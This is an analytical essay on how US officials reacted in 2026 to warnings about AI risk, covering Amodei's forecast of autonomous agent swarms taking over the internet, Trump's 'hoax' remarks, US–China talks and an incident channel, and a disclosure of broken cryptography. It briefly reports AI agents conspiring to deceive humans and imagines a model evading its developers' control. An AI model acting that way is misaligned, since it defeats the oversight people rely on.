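On September 12, Dario Amodei published a long essay that made the warning much more specific. He wrote that within six to 12 months, AI could be able to coordinate swarms of autonomous agents powerful enough to take over the internet. He argued that companies should stop competing for technical supremacy, accept outside scrutiny, and slow down together to work on safety. A series of hacks in the months before had already shown, in Garekar's words, that AI agents "can conspire to deceive humans".

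Amodei's view of China had changed less than his view of slowing down. In 2023 he had told Congress that a pause would hand power to adversaries. In June 2026 Anthropic asked for the world to have "the option" of slowing or pausing in case AI systems began to improve themselves before institutions were ready, though it conceded that this had not happened yet. By September Amodei wanted to use that option. He still described China as one of the "authoritarian powers", but he proposed that democratic governments coordinate their safety standards and negotiate with China. He wrote that voluntary action by one company would not be enough.

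His proposal took account of the usual objection that China would not wait, but did not fully answer it. If negotiations failed, the democracies would have to choose between slowing down alone and abandoning the plan. Coxon thought it "should be easy to cooperate" with Chinese developers who saw the same problems, which is optimistic because two governments can agree about a danger and still be unable to check that the other is keeping its promise.

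Some of Amodei's biggest rivals supported his call, including Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also indicated agreement. Jensen Huang, who then ran Nvidia, dismissed the risks as overblown.

### Trump's replies

On September 13, reporters at Trump's golf resort in Ireland asked him whether the AI industry should slow down. He said "we can put guardrails", but that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen". He said the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins".

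Trump gave no evidence for his claim that these were "things that won't happen." Amodei's forecast may well have been wrong, and a careful listener could have put the chance of an internet takeover within a year at a few percent. But Trump ruled it out entirely, three months after his own government had pulled two models because of what hackers might do with them. That was discounting the warning. It is less clear that he did so because of China. He mentioned China's progress alongside his dismissal, but he did not argue that the danger was unreal because China was close behind, and he might have dismissed the warning just as readily if China had no AI industry.

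The remark about "negative forces" discredits the source of the warnings without naming it. "Whoever wins AI wins" implies that winning outweighs the danger, and it treats winning as all that matters. It also assumes that somebody will win, which people who fear losing control of AI reject.

According to ABC7 San Francisco, Trump also said that winning would help address the risks. Aschenbrenner had made the same argument, but he wanted the United States to use part of its lead for safety at the critical moment. Amodei was in effect saying that that moment had come. Trump wanted to keep the lead and did not say when he would be willing to use it for safety.

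The next day, Trump joined Huang by telephone at a conference in Los Angeles. "It's a hoax," he said. "The robots are not going to be taking over the world." Calling the warning a hoax also accused the people giving it of deception. On social media, he wrote that the only safeguard the nation needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president". Taken literally, this would make safety testing unnecessary, but his administration left the testing system from June in place.

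He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant this as a reason for suspicion, but people who argue against their own financial interest are usually more believable. If strong rules would ruin these companies, their chief executives had a good reason to stay quiet, so their speaking out is some evidence that they were worried.

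Leaders in Congress were more measured. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, accepted the need for "some guardrails, some safety measures" so that AI "doesn't run away", but said that losing America's edge over China would be a national security threat. Hakeem Jeffries, the leading House Democrat, wanted "decisive action now so that we can slow down". Neither man proposed concrete steps.

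### Sacks and the case against the companies

David Sacks, by then no longer Trump's AI adviser, repeated his accusation from the previous year that Amodei was seeking regulatory capture, through rules that would lock in the lead of established companies and hobble newer ones. Sacks said that if Anthropic found its unreleased models frightening, he supported holding them back, but it should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He also told the company to stop pretending that its motive was purely altruistic, given its "massive product-liability exposure" if its products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

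Much of this criticism is fair. An agreement among the leading developers to slow down would protect them from smaller competitors, and authorities normally scrutinize agreements between competitors to restrain themselves. A company that followed an official safety standard could probably defend itself more easily in court. Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public in June, with a valuation of $900 billion, so its executives had a lot to protect. Altman had told senators only a year earlier that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous, so a listener could reasonably wonder whether something besides the evidence had changed his position.

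The support from rivals weakens the charge somewhat, because Musk, Altman and Hassabis would gain little from rules designed to help Anthropic. But they all run large laboratories that a joint slowdown might shelter from newcomers, so their agreement does not rule out self-interest among the established companies as a group. The charge is harder to make against Coxon, who had given up his job at Anthropic over the issue.

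The people who dismissed the warnings had financial interests too. Huang sold chips to nearly every laboratory that Amodei wanted to slow down. Transformer reported in June that ten Trump administration officials might together hold up to $43.8 million in SpaceX or xAI stock.

In his remark about liability, Sacks attacked the motive for Amodei's warning but accepted at least some of the danger, because a company faces massive liability for a cyberattack only if its product could plausibly enable one.

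Sacks's advice to slow down alone is also hard to reconcile with the use of the race with China to oppose safety rules. According to that argument, the United States cannot slow down alone because China would overtake it. A company that slows down alone faces the same problem with its competitors. Sacks could answer that the country loses nothing when one American company falls behind another. That is true of the race with China, but a cautious company would still lose its place to a less cautious one, and the danger to the public might hardly change.

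### The Trump–Xi summit of September

Ten days after Trump spoke of a hoax, Xi Jinping arrived in Washington for a state visit. On September 24, the day they met, Trump wrote that "Super Intelligence (SI)", his new name for AI, would be a big topic, but he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is" (The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi* (2026)). He also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

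The two governments still agreed to start a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", as Berkowitz notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The White House announced that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese government's English statement, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), continued to call it AI.

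The White House did not define "incident". American negotiators had proposed alerts for incidents that threatened national security (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). This category could cover an ordinary cyberattack as well as an AI system that escaped control. In mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

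Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, quickly set limits on dialogue. He wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control". He was objecting to who would hold power over AI, and that objection would apply whether or not the technology was dangerous.

Even a vague channel is hard to reconcile with the idea that the danger is a hoax, because a hotline is useful only if the events it covers could happen. It fits much better with a government that acknowledges some danger but refuses remedies that would lose it the lead, since warning Beijing about a runaway system would not delay any American model.

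Bessent's example shows how little an official's language about the race can reveal about his actions. In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI, as Seth reports in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (2026). In early September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won, according to Gonzalez (2026), in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*. Taken literally, that would make evidence about any other danger irrelevant, but Bessent had helped to revive the June order on testing, and within weeks of the warning he was negotiating the incident channel.

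### The Shenzhen meeting in November

In a speech in New York on November 10, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He added that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. This was the most direct acknowledgement by a senior member of Trump's cabinet that year that humans could lose control of AI, though he presented keeping control as a matter of good practice and did not say how likely he thought losing it was.

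Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent says the leaders agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. He said that this had "nothing to do with competition". He was probably right, since neither side gives up much by promising to keep people in charge of its weapons, unless it expects machines to fight better alone. The promise covers one way that people could lose control and leaves out the systems that laboratories develop for civilian use.

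BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails" but does not specify what they require. Trump said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence and were both very interested in it, but he did not define the term. At the same gathering, he opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

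The rivalry continued alongside the talks. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Bessent argued on safety grounds that American laboratories had to keep their lead, which he said was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using.

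### The December disclosure about encryption

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that unreleased models at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods, and they said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses did not affect the newer American "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers.

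The security agencies had already reacted. On December 2, the NSA urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and that it concerned algorithms in use.

Three months earlier, Trump had called the same two companies' warnings a hoax. In December his government believed them and acted before the public knew. The companies' motives had not changed, so motive cannot explain the difference. A cryptographer can check a mathematical weakness without trusting whoever found it, so there was little to gain from discrediting the source. The NSA advised replacing the encryption, which also helped the United States against China by protecting American secrets. It did not ask anyone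 to slow down the models that had broken the encryption.

### How the response varied with the danger

The table sets out the main dangers, the remedies on offer and what officials did.

| Danger | Main remedy on offer | Official response |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking with American models | Early testing, stronger safeguards, new encryption | An executive order, a two-week ban and urgent advice to sensitive networks |
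| Biological weapons | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA | Concern, but no firm plan in Congress by September |
| Theft and misuse by China | Chip controls and better security | Public accusations and tighter controls |
| Loss of control | A joint slowdown | Trump rejected it, but agreed to a dialogue, an incident channel and human involvement in military decisions |

Officials were most easily persuaded by warnings about China. Before Trump's May visit to Beijing, Kratsios wrote a memo alleging that Chinese organisations were running "industrial-scale" operations to steal American companies' most advanced AI (Axios, *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit*, 2026). Nobody in the administration called the allegation a hoax. It may well be accurate, but it also supports policies the government already wanted.

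In June, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis urged Congress to require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, so that nobody could use AI to design a pathogen and then buy the parts. Screening would not slow AI development at all, so it should have been easy to adopt if officials resisted only remedies that threatened the US lead over China. Yet in September Garekar still found only loose proposals on biological and nuclear threats. Ordinary legislative inertia explains this better than the race does.

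On loss of control, Trump rejected a slowdown, the most demanding remedy, but accepted several that required almost nothing. His statements about the danger also changed with the remedy. He said robots were not going to take over when the proposal was a slowdown, but his government spoke of shared risks and human command when it was a hotline or a promise about weapons. An official whose estimate of a danger depends on the proposed remedy is probably letting dislike of the remedy affect the estimate. The comparison is imperfect, because the hotline also covers incidents unrelated to runaway AI and because the statements often came from Bessent rather than Trump.

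### Other explanations for the pattern

Lobbying is another possible explanation for the president's decision. Most of the leading AI companies were asking for a slowdown in September, and he turned them down, so any industry influence on him must have come from people who sell chips or invest in growth, such as Huang and Sacks. Huang attended the May and September summits with Xi and spoke to the president by telephone within two days of Amodei's essay. This is good evidence that Huang had access, but only weak evidence that he changed Trump's mind, since Trump had favoured light regulation from the start.

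Electoral pressure explains Congress's response better than it explains the president's. House Democrats had a partisan reason to oppose the Great American AI Act, and by September members of both parties were under pressure from voters who had turned against AI and data centres. In most polls that year, respondents favoured stricter rules, so a president thinking only of the midterms should have sounded more sympathetic to Amodei than Trump did. Some Republicans blamed China for the public discontent. The House Energy and Commerce Committee suspected that China was encouraging opposition to American data centres and asked the White House to investigate, which made even a local complaint about electricity look like a possible sign of disloyalty.

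Distrust of Anthropic explains more. The government had fought the company over military uses of its models, the June ban applied to its products, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote the essay that Trump dismissed. Gentler treatment of a similar fault in an OpenAI model would support this explanation, but there was no clear example in 2026. Distrust also cannot be the only reason, because the NSA was using Mythos, the agencies believed Anthropic about encryption, and Trump did not change his mind when Altman and Hassabis sided with Amodei.

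The most serious alternative explanation is that officials responded to the quality of the evidence. Mythos could break into computers, and cryptographers could check the weaknesses in the algorithms, whereas Amodei's warning about the internet was a forecast. A sensible government would act faster on demonstrated dangers even if it had no rival, so this explanation doesn't require a theory of securitization.

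The quality of the evidence explains Washington's response on hacking and encryption, but it does not easily explain the agreements with China. Washington set up an incident channel without defining an incident, so no particular test result can have persuaded it. Weak evidence was enough when the remedy was easy to adopt. The quality of the evidence also cannot explain why Trump said that a takeover would not happen, because an unconfirmed forecast is a reason for more testing, not for certainty that it is false.

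Officials' response would be more informative if repeated tests showed an American model evading its developers' control and only a delay of several months could fix it. Officials who follow the evidence would accept the delay, or at least admit the danger if they refused to delay, while those who resist evidence selectively would start to question the tests. The June ban came closest to this situation, but it lasted two weeks, concerned hackers and barely reduced the American lead.
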